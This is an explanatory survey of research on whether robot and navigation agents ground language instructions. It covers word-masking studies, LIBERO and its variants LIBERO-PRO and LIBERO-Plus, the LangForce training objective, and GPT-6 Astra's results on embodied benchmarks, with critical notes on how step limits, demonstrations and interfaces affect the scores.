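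Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023, *Which way is 'right'?*) found that certain top navigation models relied only on the nouns in the instructions. This is plausible for Room-to-Room, where the route is always the shortest path and an agent can often head for the objects mentioned. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, hiding direction words lowered agents' performance by 11–23% on Room-to-Room and by 28–39% on Room-Across-Room, which has less direct routes.

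Zhu and colleagues also changed the numbers in Touchdown directions, such as how many intersections to pass. An agent that follows the changed numbers should end up in the wrong place. Two of the three agents instead did slightly better than before, so they were apparently not counting.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the link between words and images more directly, by covering the objects that an indoor instruction mentions with patches of plain colour. This lowered success by 5–24%, only two to five points more than covering the same number of random objects. Hiding the nouns in the instruction had lowered it by 20–48%. The agents relied much more on the word "piano" than on seeing the piano, which led the researchers to doubt that the agents had reliably connected the two. However, the rest of the room may have helped the agents guess what was covered, since a plain patch between kitchen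 cabinets is still a likely place for a fridge.

Hiding words only during testing has a drawback, because the agent has never had to cope without them. Schumann and Riezler hid words during training as well. Their agent's success fell when they hid direction words but stayed fairly high, whereas one of Zhu and colleagues' agents had lost 90%. Schumann and Riezler think their agent learned to work out the missing directions from the rest of the text. Hiding words only during testing therefore shows which words a trained agent relies on, but retraining is needed to show whether it could have managed without them.

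### Gibberish instructions for a robot arm

Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, corrupted the instructions in VIMA-Bench, a set of 17 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm. These instructions combine words and pictures, such as "Put the" followed by a picture of a letter R, then "on the" and a picture of a pan. (*LIBERO-PRO* later applied similar tests to newer robot models.)

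The researchers trained four models on normal instructions and corrupted the instructions only during testing. The table covers the two strongest models, which differ in how they combine the instruction with the robot's visual input. The objects were familiar but in new positions.

| Instruction | Cross-attention model | Concatenation model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Pictures hidden | 63.6% | 59.8% |
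| Words replaced by random letters | 50.8% | 44.8% |
| Words hidden | 36.3% | 39.0% |
| Everything hidden | 52.4% | 30.9% |
| Normal, no mistakes allowed | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| Everything hidden, no mistakes allowed | 45.2% | 7.0% |

The cross-attention model did better with no instruction than with the words hidden and the pictures left in. The pictures can't have made the task harder to understand, so part of the drop in performance must come from the unfamiliar format. Parekh and colleagues suggest that the models struggled because every training instruction had begun with words.

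The last two rows show how much the step budget matters. An episode normally lasts up to ten actions, and a robot without instructions can use them to try one object after another. When mistakes counted as failures, the concatenation model fell from 72.2% to 7.0% without an instruction, so it did depend on the instruction. The cross-attention model still scored 45.2% without one.

That was probably partly because the software listed the objects in a fixed order: the container first, the object to move second, and everything else after that. A model could learn to put the second object into the first without reading the instruction. When Parekh and colleagues shuffled the list but kept the normal instruction, the cross-attention model's score fell from 82.7% to 40.9%. They also found that, because only one training task used a spatula, a robot holding one could start sweeping without being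 told to, with an even chance of picking the right kind of object.

Parekh and colleagues stress that their models beat random chance even with corrupted instructions. They calculate the chance of a correct random action as 1 in 800 by adding the numbers of options for the 14 values that define a movement. For independent choices, these should be multiplied, which gives about 1 in 2 × 10²⁴. Neither figure is a very useful baseline, because the arm doesn't need to reach one exact position and almost any trained model would beat both.

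### What a gap can prove about a phrase

Even a large gap between a full model and a single-modality baseline shows only that the extra input helps on average. In the earlier mug example, an agent without language could score 80% by always heading for the sink, while an agent that recognised only the words "sink" and "shelf" could score 100%. If every command said "the red mug" and each kitchen had one mug, the second agent would still beat the first by 20 points without connecting "red" to a colour.

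Testing whether an agent uses the word "red" requires a kitchen with a red mug and a blue one, and two episodes that are identical except for the colour in the command. An agent that ignores the colour will take the same mug both times, so it will get half of the episodes right but never both in a pair.

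## LIBERO: robot policies that succeed without reading the instruction

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Researchers have used it for tests like the one with the red and blue mugs, where only the instruction changes. Several models that succeed in more than 90% of standard episodes almost never succeed when given a new instruction in a familiar scene.

### Tasks, suites and the usual test

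Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, created 130 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer. A program wrote the instructions from templates like "Open …", which the researchers derived from descriptions of everyday activities on video. As in ALFRED, each task has goal conditions, and an episode succeeds once they all hold. Most later work uses four suites of ten tasks:

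| Suite | What differs between the tasks |
|---|---|
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to put on a plate |
| Object | Which object to pick up and put down |
| Goal | What to do, with the same objects in the same layout |
| Long | Objects, layout and goal, in tasks with several stages |

Liu and colleagues designed LIBERO to study how robots can learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones, so it tests them on tasks they have already learned. Later researchers kept this feature when they adopted LIBERO as a general test of robot models. They usually run 50 episodes of each task, 2,000 in all, with the same instructions, objects and goals as in training. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts that *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes as almost invisible. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle a new room or a new command.

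An early result suggested that the wording mattered little. Liu and colleagues replaced the instructions with labels such as "Task 5", which distinguish the tasks without describing them, and their robot learned the Long tasks about as well. Its score for learning new tasks was 0.50 with the labels and 0.48 with the real instructions.

### How a model learns from demonstrations

For each LIBERO task, experts steered the simulated arm with a 3D mouse and recorded 50 demonstrations. Each one contains the camera images, the arm's state and the expert's movement at each step.

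A vision-language-action model usually starts out as a vision-language model. During training it receives the images and the instruction for one step of a demonstration and predicts the expert's movement. The software measures the error, adjusts the model's weights to reduce it, and repeats this for the other steps. This method is called behavioural cloning, and its aim is to minimise

average over steps of L(π(v, l), a)

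where v is what the robot observes, l is the instruction, a is the expert's movement, π is the model and L is the size of the error.

This formula does not measure whether the model has used the instruction. Training strengthens the influence of the words only where they help predict the movement. If every demonstration in a scene shows the arm putting salad dressing in a basket, the model can predict the movements from the images alone.

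### How much an instruction can add

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this problem as a limit on information:

I(l; a | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | a, v) ≤ H(l | v)

H(l | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the image, and H(l | a, v) is the uncertainty after also seeing the robot's action. The difference, I(l; a | v), is how much the action reveals about the instruction beyond what the image reveals. Mutual information is symmetric, so this is also how much the instruction reveals about the action beyond what the image reveals. It can't exceed H(l | v).

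Suppose that each scene in the training data comes with a single task. The image then determines the instruction, which has a probability of 1, and

H(l | v) = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits

The instruction can add nothing to the image. Now suppose that ten tasks share one scene and are equally likely:

H(l | v) = −10 × (1/10) × log₂(1/10) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits

That is slightly more information than three yes-or-no answers can give. It is an upper limit, and the instruction often adds less at a given moment. For example, putting a bowl on a plate and putting it on a stove both begin with reaching for the bowl.

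LIBERO contains both situations. In Spatial, Object and Long, each scene corresponds to one task, while all ten Goal tasks share a scene. Lian and colleagues trained one model with instructions and another without them, which gives a single-modality baseline for each suite:

| Suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
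| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| Average | 96.5% | 71.4% |

A model that never received an instruction succeeded in 71.4% of episodes. On the LIBERO-Goal suite it succeeded in 9.8%, about the rate expected from picking one of the ten tasks at random. The LIBERO-Spatial suite is supposed to test phrases that tell two identical bowls apart, but a model can identify the right bowl from the arrangement of the objects alone.

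### LIBERO-PRO: rewording an instruction and replacing it

In October 2025, Zhou and colleagues introduced LIBERO-PRO, which changes LIBERO's tasks in five ways. It can alter the objects' colour, size or appearance, move the objects, change the background, reword the instruction, or assign a different task. They tested three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, that score above 90% on the standard tasks.

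Rewording an instruction tests something different from assigning a new task. If "pick up the bottle" becomes "grab the bottle", the movement the robot has practised is still correct, so a robot that ignores language will pass. A new task such as "pick up the bowl" requires a different movement. Zhou and colleagues built the new tasks only from objects and actions in the training data, so the robot had practised the parts of each one.

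On the Goal suite, OpenVLA succeeded in at least 88% of episodes on nearly every task when the instructions were reworded. With new tasks, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero throughout, and π0.5 never got above about 4%. Zhou and colleagues' own measurements contradict their introduction, which says that models can't follow slightly rephrased instructions.

They attribute the good scores on reworded instructions to memorised movements. That is plausible for suites where the scene reveals the task, but it can't fully explain the scores on Goal, where a model has to get the task from the words. OpenVLA had probably learned to sort instructions into ten familiar commands, each with its own movement. Such a model would recognise a paraphrase but fail on an eleventh command. This also fits the earlier finding that "Task 5" worked as well as a sentence.

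Moving the objects lowered success rates almost as much as changing the task. On Goal, OpenVLA and π0 again scored zero, while π0.5 averaged 38%, with large differences between tasks. After the move, π0.5 put the cream cheese in the bowl in 98% of episodes but never put the bowl on the plate.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced a model's instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with meaningless text such as "xxx", and the robot arm still put the dressing in the basket. When they swapped the dressing for a can of alphabet soup and kept the original instruction, the arm reached for the soup. These are individual examples from scenes with one familiar task, so they don't show how often this happens. In another example, a model could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on separately, but failed when given a single instruction to do both.

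### LIBERO-Plus: small drops can have the wrong cause

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven features of the standard tasks: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the instruction's wording, the lighting, the background, image noise and the layout of the objects. Changing only the starting pose cut the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, from 97.1% to 37.2%. Rewording the instruction instead cut it to 81.5%.

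Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25 percentage points on average across ten models, the second-smallest of the seven losses. Fei and colleagues call the models "largely insensitive" to language variation, which seems too strong for a loss of that size. But they had good reason to suspect that even this partial robustness was misleading, so they ran two further tests.

In the first, they left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. They report a large drop only on Long. The lack of a large drop on Goal is hard to reconcile with Lian and colleagues' results, because a blank instruction gives a robot no way to choose among the ten Goal tasks.

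The second test replaced the target with another object in the scene, changing "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", for example. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to pick up the original object. This is much better evidence than the blank-instruction test, because doing the usual task can be a reasonable response to no command, but not to a request for a different object.

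Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen since then. The model presented in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 87.8% of all episodes and 91.2% of those with reworded instructions. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the model ABot-M0 reached 80.0% and 83.9%. Newer models cope better with unfamiliar phrasing, but rewording an instruction doesn't change the task, so these scores don't measure whether the models would follow a different command.

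### When language matters during an episode

Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated LIBERO's instructions into nine other languages, including Chinese, Arabic and French. They tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, both trained on the English instructions. The table gives the range of success rates across the nine languages:

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, English | OpenVLA-OFT, other languages | π0.5, English | π0.5, other languages |
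|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 49–64% | 97.8% | 68–75% |
| Object | 98.4% | 73–98% | 98.8% | 68–81% |
| Long | 94.5% | 65–84% | 93.4% | 71–78% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 6–15% | 97.6% | 11–17% |

On Goal, both models did little better than choosing a task at random, as did the model trained without instructions. On Spatial, however, OpenVLA-OFT did much worse with foreign instructions than that model did with none. OpenVLA-OFT evidently did not ignore the unfamiliar words, since they disrupted movements that the images should have been enough to guide.

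Dong and colleagues also looked at when the words have the most influence. For each step of an episode, they divided the predicted movement's sensitivity to small changes in the language input by its sensitivity to small changes in the visual input. The ratio varied widely, and steps with a high ratio tended to be those where a translated instruction changed the model's internal state most.

They then sorted 100 failed episodes by the first action that went wrong beyond recovery. In 53 cases the arm was moving to a target, in 18 it was grasping an object, and in 10 it was placing one. This is roughly what we would expect from the information limit. At the start of a Goal episode, the robot needs the instruction to choose between the bowl and the wine bottle. While it grasps the bowl, the image shows what to do next. After lifting the bowl, it needs the instruction again to choose between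 the plate and the stove.

To improve the results, Dong and colleagues stored the model's internal states from English training episodes. When the model received an instruction in another language, their method found the most similar stored states and shifted the current state towards them at the steps where language mattered most. This raised π0.5's average success from 55–61% to 80–82%, depending on the language. Shifting the state at every step worked almost as well, differing by less than two points, so choosing the right steps contributed little to the gain. Because the method moves the model towards states from its training, it may help the robot repeat familiar tasks without making it better at understanding Korean or following new commands.

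### LangForce: rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

To remedy this, Lian and colleagues train a model to act differently from one given only the images. Their method, LangForce, adds 64 learned tokens to a vision-language model and passes only the information in these tokens to the part that produces movements. Because the model processes its input in order, the tokens have access only to the images in one branch, where they come before the instruction, and to both the images and the instruction in the other, where they come after it.

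The training then favours actions with a high value of

log [π(a | v, l) / p(a | v)] = log p(l | a, v) − log p(l | v)

The left side compares how likely an action is with and without the instruction. The right side measures how much easier the instruction is to guess after seeing the action. If the image alone gives the correct instruction a probability of 1/10 and the action raises this to 9/10, the value is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If the scene has only one possible task, both probabilities are 1 and the value is zero. LangForce can push a model to use the information in an instruction, but it can't supply information that the data lack. Lian and colleagues consider collecting demonstrations of several tasks in each scene a more fundamental solution.

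They compared LangForce with the same basic model trained in the usual way. SimplerEnv tests models trained on recordings of real robots in a simulator, and RoboCasa consists of simulated household tasks:

| Test | Usual training | LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, all four suites | 96.5% | 98.4% |
| LIBERO, Goal only | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 52.6% |
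| Real robot, four vegetables | 59.2% | 80.8% |
| Real robot, block of a new colour | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The standard LIBERO tasks leave almost no room for improvement. RoboCasa is more informative because a version trained without instructions scored 44.7%, so the usual training gained only about three points from language. The vegetable test is also useful because the researchers recorded the demonstrations for all four vegetables in the same scene. But it counts both reaching for the wrong vegetable and dropping the right one as failures, so some of the gain could come from better handling. On SimplerEnv, the extra tokens alone raised the score to 57.5%, so most of the improvement came from the new training objective.

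### A reasoning model trained by trial and error

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model without demonstrations. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that reasons in text before it answers.

In each round, the model receives camera images and the position of the arm. It reasons about the task, then specifies how far the robot's hand should move and turn. Ordinary control software calculates the joint angles and carries out the move. At the end of the episode, the model gets a reward of 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise.

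The training method, a form of reinforcement learning, compares eight attempts at the same task from the same starting position. It makes the model more likely to repeat outputs from attempts that did better than the group's average and less likely to repeat those from worse attempts. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the software discards the group because there is nothing to compare. The untrained model succeeded in 1.6% of LIBERO episodes, so the researchers began with the three suites where it occasionally succeeded. Training on those three raised its success on Long, the fourth suite, from 0.4% to 39.0%. After training on all four, it reached 74.4% on LIBERO overall.

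Tang and colleagues compared it with π0.5 on four of LIBERO-PRO's changes. They did not run π0.5 themselves but took its scores from earlier publications:

| Test | π0.5 | Qwen3.8-27B after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Reworded instruction | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Objects with a new appearance | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

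π0.5 is better wherever the practised movement still works, and far worse wherever it doesn't. A single average over the four changes, 53.3% for π0.5 and 62.1% for the reasoning model, hides this pattern. The 0.75% is itself an average of suite results that Zhou and colleagues had rounded to whole percentages, so it is best read as "about 1%". The gap of more than 50 points is far too large for rounding to matter.

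The reasoning model trained in the same scenes, where the images alone often revealed the task, yet it still followed new instructions more than half the time. Training on scenes with only one task doesn't teach a model to use the instruction, but it doesn't necessarily make a model that already uses instructions stop. Tang and colleagues suggest that their model kept its original ability to understand commands and scenes, and that training taught it how to act on them.

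They also ran two OpenAI models on the standard LIBERO tasks with the same controls. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49.3% of episodes at medium reasoning effort and 80.6% at maximum effort, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 48.1% and 76.2%. Effort made the biggest difference on Spatial, where Astra rose from 26.0% to 82.6%. Astra scored lower than π0.5, but its result is arguably better evidence of grounding, because π0.5 had been trained on every task, while Astra received no LIBERO training in this study and presumably had to work out the task from the instruction.

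These comparisons don't show which difference between the systems matters most. π0.5 learned from demonstrations and Qwen from rewards, and they started as different models. Qwen also writes about 3,200 tokens of reasoning per move and leaves the details of movement to control software, while π0.5 produces low-level movements directly. To separate these causes, researchers could, for example, train Qwen on demonstrations with the same controls and then test it on the new tasks.

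In one experiment that varied only the amount of reasoning, Qwen's success on standard LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9% at low effort. Reasoning therefore matters a great deal for controlling the arm, although the model had trained only at high effort and may have been unprepared for less. The test also used familiar tasks, so it doesn't show that reasoning enables the model to follow new ones.

After further training in another simulator on two tasks, picking up an object and lining up blocks, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials of the same tasks on a real two-armed robot it had never used. Without that training, it succeeded in none. In a separate demonstration, Tang and colleagues asked it to choose a substance to test whether a solution was alkaline. The instruction did not name the target, so matching words to objects would not have been enough. The model chose phenolphthalein over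 iodine and ethanol and obtained the expected pink colour, though for tasks this hard it needed a detailed description of the robot and the task.

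## GPT-6 Astra on embodied benchmarks: demonstrations, step limits and cost

In autumn 2026, several research teams also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on robot tasks beyond LIBERO. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve benchmarks, and the model succeeded in more than 80% of episodes on eight of them. For these scores, the researchers gave it recorded demonstrations, allowed up to ten times the official number of steps, and paused the simulators while it was thinking.

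### The protocol and the scores

Before the tests, GPT-6 Astra used training demonstrations of each task to write a package of notes and code. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot, it usually had ten demonstrations per task. A typical package contained advice on the order of the steps, recorded arm movements, pictures of good grasps, and Python programs for adapting a stored movement to a new scene. The researchers then froze the package. Each test episode began in a fresh session with the instruction and the package, and nothing carried over to the next episode. Cai and colleagues consider the use of demonstrations fair because specialised robot models train on the same ones.

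If the model had not succeeded by the official step limit, it could usually continue the same episode up to ten times the limit, with anything it had dropped or spilled left in place. RoboLab was an exception to the protocol because it has no demonstrations to study, and BEHAVIOR was an exception because the researchers did not extend its already long step limit.

The earlier systems in this table all had the official limit, so the last column is not a like-for-like comparison with them:

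| Benchmark | Best earlier result, official limit | GPT-6 Astra, official limit | GPT-6 Astra, up to ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ | 82.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-PRO | 92.6% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| RoboDojo | 31.4% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| RoboLab | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| SIMPLE (humanoid robot) | 92.5% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| BEHAVIOR (household tasks) | 14.8% | 37.0% | – |
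| DexJoCo (robotic hands) | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
| Bench2Dex (robotic hands) | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| VLN-CE, Room-to-Room | 81.3% | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| VLN-CE, Room-Across-Room | 76.5% | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| LHPR-VLN (several goals in order) | 5.3% | 21.1% | 28.9% |

Under the official step limit, GPT-6 Astra leads on nine benchmarks, ties on Bench2Dex, and is slightly behind on RoboDojo and Room-to-Room. The best earlier results on LIBERO-PRO and Room-to-Room also came from GPT-6 Astra, running in other teams' software. For RoboDojo, Cai and colleagues list 54.2% as their result under the official limit, but in that version the robot model π0.5 proposed movements and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.6% when it controlled the robot by itself.

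Even with equal step limits, the comparisons are rough. On Bench2Dex, GPT-6 Astra made three attempts at each task, while the earlier system made 50. GPT-6 Astra's LIBERO-PRO package also seems to include notes from earlier exploration of the altered tasks, so its 98.3% score doesn't measure how well it follows a command it has never practised.

### What the demonstrations contribute

The clearest test of the demonstrations is on SIMPLE, where a humanoid robot picks up objects and hands them over. Across four tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 85 of 120 episodes (70.8%) without demonstrations and 109 of 120 (90.8%) with them. In episodes it solved both with and without demonstrations, they cut the average number of steps from 377 to 210.

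For 80 of the SIMPLE episodes, there are results for every combination of the two allowances:

| | Official limit | Up to ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without demonstrations | 81.3% | 98.8% |
| With demonstrations | 96.3% | 98.8% |

Given enough steps, GPT-6 Astra did equally well without the demonstrations. It could apparently work out the movements itself, and the demonstrations mostly saved time. Psi-0, a specialised model, succeeded in 92.5% of the same episodes within the official step limit, so GPT-6 Astra needed demonstrations, extra steps or both to beat it.

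The SIMPLE packages contain complete recordings of arm movements and programs for extracting and adjusting parts of them. A high score may therefore partly reflect the reuse of familiar movements, as with the LIBERO models that kept reaching for the usual object. GPT-6 Astra does adapt what it reuses. In one Bench2Dex task, it corrected for a work surface 4–5 cm higher or lower than in the demonstration. The researchers' experiments with demonstrations, step limits and controls all kept the original instructions, so they can't show how much the model relied on the words.

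In navigation, the model can't reuse a known route because the VLN-CE test buildings are different from the training buildings. Its notes can only describe general habits, such as how to recognise a landmark or when to stop.

Demonstrations of other tasks may not help GPT-6 Astra at all. Eight RoboDojo tasks, called the Open group, have no demonstrations of their own, so the model received notes on the other 34 tasks. It succeeded in 6 of 40 episodes (15.0%), compared with 7 of 24 (29.2%) in a separate run without notes. On RoboDojo's memory tasks, which do have their own demonstrations, its success rate was 70.0% with notes and 22.2% without. The runs with and without notes used different episodes, and the Open group's samples were small, so the notes may not have caused its lower success rate.

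### Extra steps as second chances

GPT-6 Astra succeeded roughly three times as often on RoboDojo when it was given ten times as many steps. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to detect a failed action and try something else. When folding a pair of glasses, for example, it switched to approaching them from the side, tested its grip with a small lift, and finished after the official step limit.

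Extra steps are less useful when a mistake can't be undone. In one RoboDojo episode, the model knocked over a cup, spilled the liquid and stood the cup up again, but could not put the liquid back. To benefit from extra steps, the model also has to understand what went wrong. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs for a robot arm and revised them after seeing them fail. Two rounds of revision raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 43% to 48% and Claude Opus 5's from 45% to 74%.

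A longer episode can also give the agent information it would not have in a home. Many of the manipulation benchmarks end an episode as soon as the goal conditions hold, so an agent can infer that it has not yet succeeded if the episode continues. In a jigsaw task, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the four pieces formed the required rectangle, noted that the episode had not ended, and kept adjusting them. It pulled the pieces apart and failed. In other episodes, the same signal could lead an agent to correct a mistake it would otherwise have missed.

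For the extended navigation scores in VLN-CE and LHPR-VLN, the researchers apparently restarted each failed episode with the larger step limit and counted it as a success if the new attempt worked. This added 25 successes across the three navigation tests, but 12 of them came within the official step limit, so nearly half of the improvement came from trying again rather than from taking more steps.

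On Room-to-Room, GPT-6 Astra's first attempts had an SPL of 68.5%, compared with 74.2% for the specialised system Robostral Navigate. GPT-6 Astra reached more goals than Robostral Navigate, which had a success rate of 77.4%, but took more detours. On Room-Across-Room, its nDTW was 77.9%, about five percentage points above the best figure listed for a specialised system, which suggests that it followed the described routes fairly closely. These results come from 100 episodes per dataset.

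LHPR-VLN remains the hardest of the twelve benchmarks. The agent has to reach two to four goals in order, and whenever it stops, the software moves on to the next goal without indicating whether the agent reached the last one. Cai and colleagues used only the 114 of 205 test episodes in which every target was visible along the reference route, so the full test would probably be harder. With the official step limit, GPT-6 Astra reached 54.7% of goals but completed only 21.1% of full sequences. Cai and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble keeping track of its progress, but the scores alone are weak evidence for this. If the model had an independent 54.7% chance of reaching each goal, it would complete 30% of two-goal sequences, 16% of three-goal sequences and 9% of four-goal sequences.

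### Thinking time that costs nothing

Step limits count the robot's movements and ignore the time spent choosing them. RoboDojo's official limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, but GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 55 minutes per episode on computation. Cai and colleagues estimate that a million tokens cost about a dollar, since most of them are cheap repeats of earlier input. The table gives averages per episode, without the cost of studying demonstrations:

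| Benchmark | Official limit | Up to ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ | 53 min, $1 | 54 min, $1 |
| DexJoCo | 18 min, $7 | 28 min, $11 |
| Bench2Dex | 30 min, $11 | 95 min, $34 |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | 111 min, $9 | 117 min, $9 |
| RoboDojo | 55 min, $12 | 217 min, $39 |

On RoboDojo, this works out at about $45 per success with the official step limit and $47 with the extended one. The extra steps led to more successes, but a person would have to wait more than three and a half hours for the average episode to end, during which nothing in the simulator falls, cools or burns.

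### How the interface changes the score

A model that controls a robot also needs software that supplies its images and turns its decisions into movements. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, tested how much this software matters by improving RoboDojo's official interface one step at a time, with GPT-6 Astra as the model throughout. Their test set has 111 episodes and covers all 42 tasks. The score gives partial credit, and each row keeps the changes in the rows above it:

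| Interface | Score | Full success | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official version | 29.7 | 22.5% | – |
| Keeps every image from the episode | 34.7 | 27.1% | $3.76 |
| Stops each movement after about 0.8 seconds to look again | 38.0 | 31.0% | $4.94 |
| Adds readings from the grippers | 39.8 | 33.3% | $5.51 |
| Adds distances estimated from the images | 42.4 | 35.4% | $7.74 |
| Lets the model calculate 3D positions with code, with no cap on decisions | 50.3 | 43.3% | $12.53 |

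The 22.5% comes from a larger evaluation of 2,100 episodes. The model and the instructions stayed the same, so much of its initial failure can't have come from misunderstanding the words. Knowing distances was especially useful, as depth images reduced the number of times a gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 in a review of 42 episodes.

Wang, Dang and colleagues found no clear benefit from demonstrations. A visual demonstration raised the score from 38.0 to 39.9, but a written record of the movements lowered it to 35.2. Cai and colleagues report that average success on RoboDojo rose from 15.6% to 29.7% with their packages, which contained code as well as demonstrations. The code may explain some of the disagreement. The two success rates also come from different sets of episodes, so the demonstrations may not account for the whole increase.

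The choice of movement commands can matter even more. On BEHAVIOR, GPT-6 Astra completed 1% of tasks when it had to specify joint angles and 37% when it could specify where each hand should go. The difference was much smaller on ten simple tasks in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra completed eight with joint commands and nine with hand positions. Joint commands were faster, taking 20 minutes per task instead of 33.

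*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) made the closest comparison with specialised models. EBench has 26 household, shop and factory tasks. GPT-6 Astra had the same camera views and official step limits as the specialised models, no depth images, and notes on one demonstration per task, but its thinking time was unlimited. It succeeded in 46.7% of episodes, compared with 55.3% for the best specialised model, OpenWAM-α, and 41.4% for π0.5. Its success rate was 73.2% on short tasks, 27.3% on long ones and 11.3% on those needing high precision.

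When GPT-6 Astra could hand over some of the movements to π0.5, its success rate rose to 53.0%, and with another specialised model, InternW0-Δ, it reached 56.0%. The specialised model always received the original instruction, so GPT-6 Astra could not assign it a single step, such as picking up a cup. In RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra set smaller goals for π0.5 to carry out. They succeeded in 5.8% of episodes when π0.5 acted unchecked, and in 23.6% when GPT-6 Astra checked each proposed movement first.

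### Knowing which object and being able to pick it up

Huang and colleagues used RoboColiseum, a benchmark that scores instruction following and manipulation separately. In the instruction tasks, the robot must choose an object by its colour, number or size, for example, or follow an instruction containing "or". The manipulation tasks include pouring, scooping and opening a door. The scores are out of 100 and include partial credit:

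| Model | Instruction following | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.35 | 78.33 | 45.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.60 | 82.50 | 46.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.50 | 77.71 | 40.01 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.89 | 69.38 | 38.79 |
| Paimon (specialised) | 89.61 | 67.91 | 66.13 |

This is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can connect a description to the right object, at least when the object is in view and the request is explicit. However, rewording the instructions lowered its score by 13 points, and changing the lighting and background lowered it by 16, so it is not completely reliable.

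The task labels don't always identify the ability that failed. All four general models scored zero on stacking bowls, which is labelled as spatial reasoning, mainly because they used up their steps on failed attempts to grip the rim. In another task, GPT-6 Astra chose the right object, a pot, but gripped it badly until the researchers gave it detailed advice. It then lined up both hands with the handles.

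Cai and colleagues also describe failures of perception and checking. GPT-6 Astra wrongly identified a mug as hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, although the peg had not gone through the handle. In a longer task, it interpreted the instruction correctly, stored a laptop and hung up some headphones, but then went back to adjust an earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand.

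A benchmark can also fail an agent that follows the instruction exactly. One Bench2Dex instruction is to put three condiments into a box, but the success test also requires two of the bottles to be upright, which the instruction does not mention.

### Trials on real robots

Cai and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra on eight real robots, without demonstrations. People supplied written information about each robot on most platforms, and sometimes advice on the task. The results depended heavily on the kind of task:

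| Task | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth on one of the robot arms | 2 of 4 |
| Navigation and search | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug into a socket | 0 of 11 |

The first row somewhat overstates GPT-6 Astra's performance, because its 18 trials appear to include three in which a robotic hand picked up a toy using scripts written by a person. When the model wrote the code for that task itself, it failed all three times.

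The plug trials mostly tested sight and control. The robots often could not see the pins and the socket clearly, and some trials ended when the arm hit something and shut down. GPT-6 Astra sometimes worked around poor visibility. While holding a flower above a vase with one arm, it moved the other arm's camera to view the opening, then put the flower in.

In the navigation trials, the robot lost track of its heading and sometimes of whether it had already reached the goal area. When told to pass a blue chair on the left, it kept checking which side the chair was on instead of moving forward. The 39% success rate can't be compared directly with VLN-CE results, because this robot had no collision detection and estimated its position only from its commanded speeds.

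Real robots also can't use extra time freely. A humanoid's two successful attempts to pick up a plush toy and drop it back on the table took 75 and 88 minutes, and it spent about 90% of each run waiting for the model. Another robot's torso overheated in both attempts to collect flowers.

### A breakfast test with a running clock

Cai and colleagues propose a different kind of benchmark, in which people state requests naturally, the agent receives no demonstrations of the task, and the environment keeps changing while it plans. Their main example is "Could you make me breakfast?", said by someone who is leaving in 15 minutes.

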